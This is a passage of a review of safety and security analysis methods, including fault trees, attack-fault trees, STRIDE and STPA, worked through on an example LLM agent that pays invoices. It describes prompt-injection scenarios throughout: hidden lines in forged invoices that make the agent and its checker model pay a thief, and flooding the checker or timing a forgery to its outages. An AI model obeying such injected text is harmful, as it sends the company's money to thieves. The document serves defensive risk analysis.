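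That credit is reasonable, because a stray electrical fault can't deliberately bypass the lock. Crediting a check for accidental errors with stopping attacks would be much riskier, since the check may do nothing against someone who knows about it. Armato and colleagues also give the attack the lowest possible occurrence score because the lock prevents it. That might be fair for a well-designed lock whose key stays secret, but training a language model to ignore instructions in invoices provides no comparable barrier.

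The paper criticises FMVEA for relying on expert judgment about how safety and security interact, and calculates its own correlation factors from the chip's circuit diagram. Nobody has an equivalent diagram for a language model. The paper also treats the logical, traceable changes in the risk priority numbers as evidence that the method is valid, but those changes follow from the formula and would look just as logical if the correlation factors were wrong.

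### Microsoft's lists of failures

A tester can take some of the rows from a published list. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) listed 11 intentional and six unintentional failures. Earlier lists had covered one kind or the other, and the researchers wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to have both in one place.

They sort failures by intent, so entries that look alike can end up on different lists. They class "common corruption", where a model can't handle a tilted or noisy image, as unintentional, and a "perturbation attack", where somebody deliberately alters the input, as intentional. In one of their examples of an attack, somebody adds noise to an X-ray so that a model calls a normal scan abnormal. In a combined worksheet, both entries would share a failure mode, since in each case the model gives the wrong answer to an altered image.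 Like Vinay's list, theirs has entries that are not failure modes, such as "incomplete testing".

The paper's most useful observation for detection is that seven of the 11 attacks involve no breach of access in the traditional sense. The attacker sends a query as a legitimate user would. The thief who e-mails an invoice does the same, so a control that looks for unauthorised logins would find nothing.

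Marshall and colleagues built on this list and rated the severity of each attack. They rate an attack that makes a model give a particular wrong answer as "critical", and one that causes random wrong answers as only "important". The invoice company shouldn't copy these ratings, because severity in an FMEA depends on what the system does with the answer. If random errors send payments to strangers, the company could lose as much money as it would if an attacker directed the payments to himself.

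Microsoft published a separate list of failure modes for AI agents in April 2025. According to *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, Microsoft's red team used failure mode and effects analysis to study existing and envisaged agents. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) says the team also drew on its own attacks, had colleagues vet the list and interviewed outside developers.

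The 2025 list divides failures into safety and security, whereas the 2019 list divides them into unintentional and intentional. Security failures damage the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the agent, while safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society. If an agent makes a payment because of a hidden instruction, the failure is arguably both. An assessor who uses both lists should therefore ignore their headings and record the cause of each failure separately.

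The 2026 update added seven categories, including malicious instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools and misleading material planted early in a session to influence later decisions. The accounts manager can look for an accidental counterpart to each. A careless developer could write a misleading tool description, and an honest supplier's old e-mail could influence a decision months later. For each accidental row, the tester can consider how a thief might cause the failure on purpose.

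### STRIDE-AI and SAHARA

Mauri and Damiani start from assets, the things a machine-learning project produces and uses, rather than the functions of a finished system. They list how each data asset can fail. A labelled data set, for example, fails if it loses enough items, gains enough false ones or has enough of its labels changed. The failure is the same whether someone changed the labels by mistake or deliberately. The analyst then identifies the security property that the failure would violate and uses the matching STRIDE category to look for attacks.

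STRIDE-AI redefines the security properties for machine learning. A model is available only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise, so a model that answers promptly with nonsense counts as unavailable. Authorization means that only authorized parties can give the model inputs and receive its outputs. The invoice agent violates this property by design because its job includes reading messages from strangers. STRIDE-AI would be more useful to the developer who trained the model than to a company that bought it.

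SAHARA, which combines the car industry's hazard analysis with a search for attacks, also uses STRIDE. It rates the resources and know-how that an attack requires, whereas FMVEA rates those that the attacker has. This is an advantage for the invoice agent. Adding a hidden line takes little more than a word processor. Once ordinary software forces a clerk to phone the supplier, the thief would also have to intercept the call or change the number in the vendor record. SAHARA's ratings could reflect that extra difficulty, while FMVEA's attack score would stay at 11.

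SAHARA selects threats by severity, which suits a company with little time because the tester can stop work on attacks that cannot lead to a serious loss. Like FMVEA, however, it can miss attacks that have several stages. For example, a message that only reveals the $10,000 limit may look too harmless to pursue, even if it is the first stage of a theft. *Threat and Risk Assessment Methodologies in the Automotive Domain*, a review of the car industry's techniques, also proposes classifying threats to decide how many countermeasures to consider.

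### Evidence for the methods

The evidence for these methods is mostly worked examples. Schmittner and colleagues analyse one test stand, and Mauri and Damiani analyse one system that predicts equipment failures for a renewable energy company. These examples show that each team could fill in its own tables, but not whether another team would find the same threats or score them similarly. Armato and colleagues compare their method with a conventional analysis, but only for one register, and they chose the correlation factors themselves.

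Microsoft's red team tested its first list in a different way, by attacking working agents for a year after publishing it. The results confirmed some predictions, contradicted others and revealed unanticipated failures. Microsoft uses phrases such as "very high frequency" instead of counts to describe how often the main failures occurred, so readers can't work out what share of weaknesses the original list would have caught. Specialists across the company had checked that list, but it still needed seven more categories after a year.

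The invoice company could run its own small comparison by having the tester analyze the agent with STRIDE while a second person uses Microsoft's 2026 list, with neither seeing the other's results. Threats that only one of them found would reveal gaps in the other's list or in how that person used it. If the company then paid someone to attack a test copy of the agent, it could count the successful attacks that neither person had written down.

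## Modelling combinations of faults and attacks with trees

FMVEA lists a smudged scan and a hidden instruction in the same table, but each row still starts from a single cause. A fault tree starts from the loss, called the top event. The analyst writes it at the top of a page, works out what could directly cause it, then does the same for each cause, stopping at basic events, which are simple enough to count or judge on their own.

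### Gates and cut sets

Gates show how the events combine. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur. Attack trees use the same gates, with an attacker's goal at the top and single attack steps at the bottom. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) traces fault trees to a study of ballistic missiles at Bell Labs in 1961, and attack trees to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced 30 years later.

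Fault trees and attack trees can have the same structure. For example, a wooden gate in a fence breaks if the planks rot, or if the hinges rust, which takes iron, damp and time. A burglar can get through the gate by cracking the planks, or by dislodging the hinges, which takes a fragile alloy, a crowbar and enough strength. Both trees have the form "a, or (b and c and d)". If a tree contains only AND and OR gates, its mathematics is the same whether it describes faults or attacks.

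A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of them would prevent the top event. The wooden gate has two minimal cut sets, {a} and {b, c, d}. The set {a, b} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because a alone breaks the gate. In trees of this kind, further faults or attacks cannot undo a failure, so the minimal cut sets describe every way of reaching the top event. Their number can grow exponentially with the size of the tree, so analysts sometimes list only the sets below a certain size. This risks leaving out combinations of faults and attacks, because a set that contains both has at least two events.

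### The invoice agent's tree

For the invoice agent, the top event is a payment to an account that the supplier doesn't own. A small tree needs 11 basic events. "The checker" is the second language model.

| Letter | Basic event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| K | A change of bank made by phone never reaches the vendor record | Accident |
| N | A supplier changes banks and gives notice by e-mail | Normal event |
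| M | The agent misreads a digit of the new account number | Accident |
| T | The e-mail search times out and finds nothing | Accident |
| X | The agent uses another supplier's account | Accident |
| O | The checker is down because of an ordinary outage | Accident |
| F | A thief takes the checker down with enormous documents | Attack |
| I | The agent obeys a hidden line in a forged invoice | Attack |
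| J | The checker obeys the same line | Attack |
| H | A thief sends a false notice of a new bank from a supplier's mailbox | Attack |
| V | An intruder edits an account number in the vendor record | Attack |

Event N is harmless in itself, but M and T do no damage without it. The tree also assumes that a working checker catches every mix-up between suppliers, and every payment caused by a hidden line unless it obeys the line too. The checker can't catch a misread digit, and it approves the payments that follow from K, T, H or V, because in those cases the agent has kept to the payment rule. The whole tree then fits into one expression:

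Wrong payment = K or H or V or [N and (M or T)] or [X and (O or F)] or [I and (J or O or F)]

Multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra, gives ten minimal cut sets:

| Causes | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| Accidents only | {K}, {N, M}, {N, T}, {X, O} |
| Attacks only | {H}, {V}, {I, J}, {I, F} |
| Mixed | {I, O}, {X, F} |

In {I, O}, the agent obeys injected text while an ordinary outage has taken the checker down. Separate analyses tend to miss this kind of mixed cause. A separate fault tree would pair the outage only with a mix-up between suppliers, and in a separate attack tree the checker would fail only when the thief defeats it. Merging the two finished lists of cut sets would not produce {I, O}.

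The other mixed set, {X, F}, is less worrying because a thief who floods the checker gains nothing if the agent then happens to pay the wrong honest supplier. Cut sets identify which combinations are possible, but analysts still have to consider which ones an attacker would want.

The list also shows the effect of changing the design. If the payment software held each order until the checker answered, four of the ten sets would disappear: {X, O}, {X, F}, {I, O} and {I, F}. The thief's flood of documents would then delay payments instead of letting forgeries through. The three single-event sets would remain because they don't involve the checker.

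O and F each appear under two gates, so the diagram is not strictly a tree, and calculating values gate by gate from the bottom up can give wrong answers. Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues give an example in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* in which an attacker must do a or b, and also b or c. Steps a, b and c take 3, 2 and 4 units of time. The quickest option at each OR gate takes 2, and adding these gives 4. But the attacker needs to do b only once, so the true answer is 2. Software avoids this mistake by converting the tree into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no branches in which no path includes the same event twice. The diagram can become enormous if the events are in a bad order, though there are good rules of thumb for choosing the order.

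### Three ways to join the trees

Fovino and colleagues proposed the simplest combination in 2009. As Chockalingam and colleagues describe it, the analyst draws a fault tree for random faults, then adds an attack tree under any event that an attacker could also cause. In the invoice agent's fault tree, "the checker is down" would become an OR gate whose inputs are the ordinary outage and the flood of documents. If the analyst also added the hidden line under "the agent uses the wrong account", the mixed set {I, O} would appear.

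The method assumes that attackers want to cause the accidents already in the tree. Kolb and colleagues point out that attackers often use a fault only as a step towards another goal, such as stealing data. The method also models only the influence of attacks on faults. The analyst can show a thief causing an outage, but has no clear way to show a thief sending the forged invoice because an outage has begun.

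Component fault trees divide a large tree into modules, one for each part of the system, so the invoice company could redraw only the checker's module when it changed models. Steiner and Liggesmeyer proposed adding attacks to these trees because maintenance connections were opening more and more systems to outsiders. They write that a tree with both kinds of event can't be analysed in the normal way, although Kolb and colleagues treat it as an ordinary fault tree. Steiner and Liggesmeyer keep probabilities for faults separate from ratings for attacks. If the checker is down 1% of the time and the hidden line is rated "high", the set {I, O} gets the pair (0.01, high), while {K} gets only a probability.

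The attack-fault trees in Kumar and Stoelinga's *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017) mix faults and attacks freely and add gates for order and dependency. A sequential AND gate forces steps into an order, so it can model a thief who floods the checker and then sends the forgery. A priority AND gate only checks whether events occur in a given order. It suits the mixed set, where the outage is accidental but must begin before the payment order reaches the checker. With a functional dependency gate, one event triggers several others. For example, if the checker and the e-mail search ran on the same server, a failure of that server would cause both O and T.

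The analyst also describes the attacker's resources and skills. Software translates the tree into a network of timed automata (models of systems that change state over time) and simulates the network many times to estimate the likelihood, cost and duration of an attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, objects that these automata become unmanageable for larger trees. He adds that the measures follow from how the automata work rather than from a stated definition, so it is hard to judge how well they match the system's actual vulnerability.

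### The clash at the OR gate

Fault trees and attack trees may look the same, but analysts calculate OR gates differently in each. Suppose two independent events below an OR gate have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. In a fault tree, both can happen, so the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap:

0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.44

In an attack tree, the usual assumption is that the attacker picks the most promising option:

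max(0.3, 0.2) = 0.3

The 0.44 is the probability that at least one of two things happens when both have their chance. The 0.3 is the probability that one attempt succeeds, given that an attacker makes an attempt and chooses well. The difference carries upwards through the tree. In a slightly larger example, Budde and colleagues get 0.455 by the fault-tree method and 0.35 by the attack-tree method. (A summary table by Stoelinga and colleagues gives the minimum for attack trees, but this appears to be a slip, because their text gives the maximum.)

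Neither calculation is right for every attack. A burglar who sets off the alarm on the first attempt may not get a second, and 0.3 is then reasonable. A thief who e-mails invoices can try one trick today and the other tomorrow, so the probability is 0.44 if the tricks succeed or fail independently. If the second trick works only where the first would have worked anyway, trying both doesn't help, and the probability is 0.3 again.

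The choice matters more when an accident can cause the same event. Suppose an accident with a probability of 0.1 joins the two tricks under one OR gate. Treating all three as accidents gives 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.50. Treating all three as the thief's options gives 0.3, which ignores the accident. If the thief makes one attempt, using the better trick, and the accident is independent of it, the probability of the event is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37.

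Stoelinga and colleagues found that the analysis methods for all six combinations of fault and attack trees they examined ignored this distinction. They conclude that a mixed tree needs two kinds of OR gate, one for events that happen by chance and one for options an attacker chooses between. The tree's author should also state how many attempts the attacker gets, whether those attempts are independent, and what period the probabilities cover. For example, the 0.1 might be the probability of an accident in a year, while the 0.3 might apply only if a thief turns up.

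AND gates have a similar problem when the values are times. If several parts wear out in parallel, the event above the gate occurs when the last one fails, so the gate should take the longest time. But if a lone burglar has to switch off an alarm and then quiet the dog, the gate should add the two times.

### An attacker who waits for a fault

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg avoids needing two OR gates by treating the basic events differently. Faults happen with a probability, while attack steps happen if the attacker decides to pay for them. An uncertain attack step becomes an AND gate that joins the attacker's payment to a chance event. The analysis then finds the Pareto front, which is the set of strategies that no other strategy beats on both cost and probability.

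Both answers about the two tricks make sense under this method. If each trick costs the thief $10, trying only the better one gives a 0.3 probability of success for $10, and trying both gives 0.44 for $20. A thief who tries the better trick first and uses the other only if it fails will need the second trick 70% of the time, so the expected cost falls to $17.

The same method shows why mixed cut sets are easy to underestimate. In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's example, a system has two components, and disabling either one shuts it down. Each component has a 0.5 probability of being faulty, and it is disabled only if it is faulty and the attacker pays 10 to attack it. An attacker who must choose before seeing any faults can attack one component for 10, with a 0.5 chance of success, or both for 20, with a 0.75 chance. An attacker who sees the faults before choosing attacks only one faulty component,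 if there is one, and so has a 0.75 chance of success at a cost of at most 10 and an expected cost of 7.5.

Suppose the invoice agent obeys 30% of hidden lines and the checker is down 1% of the time. If the thief's timing is independent of outages, a forged invoice succeeds through {I, O} with a probability of 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. But if the company rents the checker from a provider that announces outages on a public web page, the thief can wait for an announcement before sending the invoice. This raises the probability to close to 0.3, about a hundred times higher.

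This weakens an argument that Kolb and colleagues report from the work on component fault trees. The argument is that an attack is very unlikely to cause a disruption if it appears only in cut sets with several improbable, independent faults. Kolb and colleagues reply that the same is true of any event. A more serious problem is that the attacker's timing may depend on all the faults, even if the faults are independent of each other. The analyst therefore has to establish what an attacker could observe before multiplying the probabilities in a mixed cut set.

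Mixed sets don't always dominate, however. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg tested the method on an attack-fault tree for an oil pipeline, with the expected time an attack takes as its cost. Of more than two billion possible strategies, four were worth considering:

| Attacker's cost in time | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 |
| 346 | 0.0040 |
| 541 | 0.0538 |
| 546 | 1 |

The attack with a cost of 346 works only if a particular accidental failure also occurs, and it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the risk. At a cost of 546, the attacker does not need an accidental failure. The certainty in the last row follows from the assumption that an attack step always succeeds once the attacker has met its cost. The costs are apparently in days, so the two longest attacks would take longer than the one year that the fault probabilities cover.

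### Consequences, repairs and dependence

Three other methods cover things that ordinary trees omit, and each needs more data.

An attack-tree bow-tie has a fault tree on the left, with attack trees under its basic events, and the hazard in the middle. On the right, an event tree branches into what might happen next. For the invoice agent, the branches could show whether the bank recalls the payment and whether the recipient gives the money back. The analyst gives each cut set one likelihood level for accidents and another for attacks, and these levels can be rough. The event tree's branches also need likelihoods, which should differ by cause, since a stranger who receives money by mistake is more likely to return it than a thief is.

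Boolean-driven Markov processes add time and repair. Each basic event becomes a small model that moves between states, such as working and failed, and one event can trigger a change in another. The company could then study how long the checker stays down as well as how often it fails. The analyst needs a failure rate and a repair rate for each fault, which the company could take from its logs, and the average time to success for each attack step. The standard model assumes that this time follows an exponential distribution, which poorly describes a thief who learns from each rejected invoice. Under that assumption, an attacker who has been trying for a month is no closer to success than one who has just begun.

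Bayesian networks replace gates with tables of conditional probabilities, so they can represent events that tend to occur together. Ordinary trees assume that basic events are independent, which is doubtful for the attack-only set {I, J}. Suppose the agent and the checker each obey 10% of hidden lines. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of lines. But the models read the same line and may have similar weaknesses. If the checker obeys 80% of the lines that fool the agent, both fail on 8% of lines. A company could measure this figure by giving the same test lines to both models. Other figures are harder to get, and an event that depends on five yes-or-no causes needs a table of 32 probabilities. Budde and colleagues consider such tables usually unknowable for attacks.

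### The fourteen-method survey and later work

Kolb and colleagues compared fourteen methods, including these, in their survey of work published up to 2020. Seven combine fault trees with attack trees. Five of the fourteen can express all four interactions between safety and security that the locked door illustrates: attack-fault trees, Boolean-driven Markov processes, Bayesian networks, and the modelling languages Alloy and Event-B. All five use general-purpose constructs, not ones designed for these interactions.

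One such device is a NOT gate, which Kolb and colleagues use to show a conflict in component fault trees. The invoice agent's conflict over unexplained changes of account would look like this:

(K and R) or (Z and not R)

R means that the agent trusts the vendor record when it finds no notice of a change, and Z means that a thief sends a simple forgery with no hidden line. The expression shows the conflict but does not measure how much protection against thieves the company gives up to serve honest suppliers. It also makes cut sets harder to interpret, because adding R to a set can now prevent a loss.

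Analysts might need only a general device, and a new symbol has no value in itself. Kolb and colleagues concede that larger case studies would help settle whether a general device is enough. The biggest tree they found for any of the fourteen methods had 24 gates, although engineers have studied much larger systems for safety or security alone. They also found no new measures of the interaction and little analysis of trade-offs. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg has since filled part of that gap with a curve of cost against probability.

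Some later work makes the trees easier to build or exchange. In *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel*, Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues extend a data format that suppliers of vehicle parts can use to share safety and security information. The existing format could describe fault trees but did not allow an attack as a basic event. Their version makes an attack a type of failure, so an attack can go anywhere in a tree that a fault can. They illustrate it with an automated car in a rear-end collision. The extension could save engineers from copying information by hand, but it adds no way to represent a conflict.

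*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFT-GT, software that generates attack-fault trees semi-automatically. Its developers consider large trees infeasible to draw by hand. Safety experts supply a fault tree, and SAFT-GT adds attacks based on public catalogues of vulnerabilities in the system's components. It can repeat the analysis while a drone is running and pass the risk to the software that decides whether the drone should fly home. The developers report that generation is fast enough for this and that domain experts found the tool relevant.

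Their attack likelihoods are questionable. They come from a public score that predicts whether anyone will exploit a vulnerability within 12 months of its disclosure, not whether somebody will attack this drone. The developers leave out attacker profiles because experts would have to write them by hand and might get them wrong. The software also converts the finished tree into a fault tree for analysis, which presumably treats an attacker's choice as another random event. The catalogues would help little with the invoice agent, since a sentence hidden in an invoice doesn't depend on a known defect in a particular version of a program.

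*Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to introducing a new construct. It adds defences to the tree, along with an inhibition gate that lets a defence block an event unless something disables the defence. In its small example, a fault C1 and an attack A1 together bring down the system. With a defence in place, the same loss also requires a fault C3 that disables the defence, so the cut set grows from {C1, A1} to {C3, C1, A1}. In the invoice agent, the checker's outage corresponds to C3. An AND gate can express the same combination, as it does in the agent's own tree, but the inhibition gate lets an analyst switch a defence on or off and compare the resulting lists of cut sets.

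They used the method on a cloud service that the Argentine company Ascentio is developing to control satellites. The tree has 22 listed cut sets. Ten of these are the possible pairs of five attack steps, and a single defence removes them all. Six others, including an insider attack and malware, have no defence. The list only shows which cut sets the defences remove, so it would not reveal a defence that creates a new danger, such as the lockout that worried the ship's safety engineers. The list also has no probabilities.

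Only one of the 22 cut sets mixes attacks with an accident. It combines a password, a user name and a human error, and multi-factor authentication removes it. But human error also appears as a cut set of its own. If both entries refer to the same error, the mixed set is not minimal, and authentication would not prevent that error from causing a failure. They may refer to different errors, since a companion paper on the same system lists four numbered human errors.

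*Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a language for asking precise questions about such a tree. An analyst can fix some events or defences and ask whether the top event is then possible or certain. For the invoice agent, the analyst could ask whether a hidden line can cause a wrong payment when the checker neither obeys it nor suffers a flood. The analyst would also have to rule out every cause unrelated to the line, because a forgotten phone call would otherwise make the answer "yes". Even then, the answer is "yes" because of the ordinary outage. The paper lists eight questions about the satellite service and a system that protects the electricity grid from overload by car chargers, but it doesn't report the answers.

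## Analysing unsafe actions whatever their cause

Fault trees and attack trees suit losses that begin with a failed part or an attack, but some accidents begin with neither. Slides from INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, describe a spacecraft whose software cut the engines when sensors on its legs detected the ground. The sensors were so sensitive that they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software did not need to run that early, but its engineers had started it ahead of time to even out the processor's load. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

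No part had broken, and the software did what its requirements specified. The slides call such cases "unsafe but not unreliable". If the invoice company's scanner stops working, it is unreliable but not unsafe, because payments are only delayed. The payment to the supplier's old account was more like the spacecraft accident. A clerk had forgotten to update the record, but the agent, the e-mail search and the second model all worked as the company had designed them.

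System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands instead of failed parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects.

### From losses to scenarios

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method in four steps. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that would lead to them in the worst conditions. Negating each hazard gives a constraint on the system. For the invoice agent, the constraint is that no approved payment order may name an account the supplier doesn't own.

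Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or a language-model agent. Separate arrows show its commands, which STPA calls control actions, and the feedback it receives. Thomas (2024) divides a controller into a process model, its current representation of what it controls, and a control algorithm, which selects commands based on that model. The spacecraft's process model was wrong, but its control algorithm was sensible, since engines should stop after a landing.

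In the third step, the analyst considers whether each command could cause a hazard if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time. The analyst ignores causes and existing safeguards at this stage.

The analyst considers causes last, writing loss scenarios that explain why a controller might give each unsafe command. Other scenarios cover cases where the controller gives a correct command but something else carries it out badly, as when payment software drops the first zero of an account number.

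### The command to release a payment

For the invoice agent, the most important command is "release payment", which the agent gives to the payment software. The third step produces four entries:

| How the command could go wrong | Example | Could money go to the wrong account? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent never pays a valid invoice | No |
| Wrongly given | The agent pays an account that the supplier doesn't own | Yes |
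| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before a clerk has entered a change the supplier reported | Yes |
| Wrong duration | A monthly payment continues after the supplier has given up the account | Yes, if somebody else now owns it |

The first entry would matter if the company had listed unpaid suppliers as a loss. STPA can only find ways that listed losses could happen, so a company that did not include the theft of its price lists in the first step would not find an attack that steals them.

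The scenarios for the second entry include both the smudge and the hidden line. In each case the agent misidentifies the supplier's account, then gives the same unsafe command.

### Where the attacker comes in

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, use this overlap as the basis of STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security. They want security engineers to focus less on threats and more on the structure that allows a threat to cause a loss. The first three steps are the same for accidents and attacks because both involve the same losses, hazards and unsafe commands. The analyst adds deliberate causes only when writing the scenarios. For example, an air-defence crew may fire on a friendly aircraft because either a broken radio or an enemy trick led them to mistake it for an enemy.

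The practical argument for leaving intent until the last step is that a company knows little about its attackers but a good deal about its own system, which it can change. It also has far fewer unsafe commands to study than possible attacks, and a constraint on a command may stop an attack that nobody has thought of. Intent still matters in the last step because a thief can arrange several unlikely conditions at once.

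In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) later proposed one definition covering both safety and security. She concluded that security engineers should look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out.

*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) combines safety and security analysis in one procedure. The analyst maps the control diagram onto the devices and network links that implement it, then considers how an attack on each could alter or block a command or a piece of feedback. Kolb and colleagues list its application as synchronous islanding, in which part of an electricity grid runs separately but in step with the rest. For the invoice agent, the analyst would trace the "release payment" command through the server that runs the agent, the connection to the payment software and the link to the bank. A thief who controlled any of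 these might not need to mislead the language model.

Prompt injection weakens the case for leaving attackers until the last step. An STPA diagram has separate arrows for commands and feedback, but a language model receives both in the same context. An invoice that the analyst has drawn as information can therefore act as a command, as if the thief were a controller missing from the diagram. When drawing the control structure for such an agent, the analyst should mark every input that an outsider can write.

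### One constraint for a misprint and an injection

No program can check directly whether a supplier owns an account, so the company needs a constraint that software can check. Both the smudge and the hidden line do harm because text from an invoice can decide which account receives the money. The company could therefore adopt this constraint:

*A supplier's bank details may change only through a channel that invoice text cannot reach.*

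The payment software would hold any payment order to an account not listed in the vendor record. Only a clerk could change the record, after phoning the supplier on the recorded number.

Suppose the supplier really has changed banks and the agent misreads a 3 as an 8 in the new account number. The software holds the payment because the misread number isn't in the record, and the clerk phones the supplier to get the correct one. Suppose instead that the agent obeys a hidden line and orders a payment to a thief. The software holds this payment too, because the thief's account isn't in the record, and the clerk learns from the real supplier that its bank details haven't changed. The software holds both payments even if the second model approved them, because it compares each account number with the record, and that check doesn't depend on whether the sender was honest.

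The constraint has to cover the supplier's phone number too, or a thief could change the number first and then answer the clerk's call. The agent must not have permission to edit the vendor record. Clerks also shouldn't copy new details from the agent's summary of an invoice, because a hidden line in the invoice can influence the summary.

The constraint does not help the supplier that sold a division, because its old account is still in the record. The company also needs the rule from its failure analysis that a payment must wait whenever the invoice and the record disagree. This rule relies on the agent to report the difference, and a hidden line might stop it from doing so. Even then, the thief would gain nothing if the agent ordered payment to the recorded account.

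### Studies of AI systems

Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for safeguarding an AI company's internal research agent, whose trustworthiness was unknown, and identified technical, human and organisational causes of loss that the plan had not made explicit. The plan was only a sketch, and Mylius doesn't claim that other systematic methods would have missed these causes.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, studied a simpler agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send e-mails. In their main example, which involves no attack, a user's private medical appointment clashes with a meeting, and the agent reveals the appointment when it e-mails the user's colleagues about the new time. Doshi and colleagues note that an attack could also make the agent disclose sensitive details.

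One adaptation of STPA starts by listing what each person values and turning those values into losses. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value prompt news, so another is a late update. These losses lead to two requirements, that e-mails contain only essential details and that everyone at a meeting hears of any change. The requirements are then rewritten as rules that software can check. One rule forbids sending private data to the recipient, and the other requires an e-mail to every attendee straight after each change.

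To test the rules, they described the agent's tools and messages in Alloy, a language for logical models, and used its analyser to search every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence that put private data into an outside e-mail. With the rules and the required confirmations, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is good evidence that the rules work in the model, but a real agent would also need correct labels on its data. If a tool labelled the medical appointment "public", the first rule would not stop the leak.

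The procedure as described also leaves out the control diagram and the four-way check of each command, so it is a better test of deriving rules from losses than of STPA as a whole.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that itself uses a language model to carry out safety analyses. The controllers in the analysis include the model, a layer that validates the model's output, a system for combining votes, a gate that controls what leaves the tool, and an engineer on call. The analysis produced 21 principles for what the tool writes and eight for the machinery around it, each linked to the code that enforces it. Part of the evidence comes from having leading language models use the tool to analyse its own design. This is useful for checking consistency but less so for finding omissions, since the models may overlook the same things in the tool's design as in any other.

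Neither Mylius nor Doshi and colleagues compared their findings with those of FMEA or threat modelling on the same system. STPA's developers say that, in comparisons in other industries, STPA found all the scenarios that fault trees and FMEA found, and many more in which no component failed. Those results are encouraging, but they don't show how STPA performs on a language model that takes instructions from strangers. Mylius recommends a pilot in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with those of the company's current techniques and record the cost. The invoice company could do this with "release payment", using its completed FMEA worksheet and STRIDE table for the comparison.

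### Numbers, judgment and missing parts

STPA does not give probabilities. Kolb and colleagues classify it as qualitative and useful for identifying hazards and unwanted behaviour, whereas most of the tree methods in their survey can also calculate likelihoods. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs. For example, STPA can show the invoice company why it should hold a payment, but not whether the prevented losses would justify the clerks' time on the phone.

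Mylius replies that expert judgment may be the most appropriate basis where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, go further and call full probabilistic analysis impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against attackers who adapt. An analyst would have to list every possible harmful event and estimate how often each would occur. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that estimates may lead to more cost-effective safeguards once enough data exist. The invoice company could add its misprint rates to the STPA scenarios and leave the malicious scenarios without numbers.

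Engineers have also tried to make STPA itself quantitative. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) describes a version of STPA-SafeSec for connected cars that uses STRIDE to find threats and Bayesian networks to estimate risk. Li, Liu and Li criticise this and similar methods for combining a safety analysis with a security analysis without modelling how each affects the other. They are proposing a rival method, but their criticism is fair if the network treats a fault and an attack as independent when one makes the other more likely.

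The results of STPA also depend on the analyst. One analyst might draw the second model as a controller that can block payments and another as a source of advice, so they would examine different commands. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios to guide beginners who get stuck and help reviewers find gaps. This should make two analysts' scenarios easier to compare, though it can't correct a diagram that both have drawn badly.

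A more structured analysis also produces more paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items an analysis produces can grow exponentially, and proposes using language models to help manage them. Mylius replies that a company can start with its worst losses, and cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. One of the pilot's two authors also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, so an independent trial would be more persuasive.

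The most serious objection for security is that an attacker may use a part that isn't in the diagram. The program that converts PDF invoices to text gives no commands, so an analyst might leave it out. If it had a flaw that let a specially made PDF run code on the server, a thief could send orders to the payment software without going through either language model. The bank-details constraint would still block an order to an unknown account, unless the thief could also change the vendor record from that server.

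Several extensions address this weakness. STPA-SafeSec's map of devices and links should include the server if the map is detailed enough. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, by Yu, Wagner and Luo, adds the movement of data to the diagram, which would bring in the PDF converter because every invoice passes through it. They compared their version with the original on only one use case. *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety* (2019), a University of Southampton thesis, combines accidents and attacks in one model to address several of STPA's shortcomings in security. It develops the method through two case studies.

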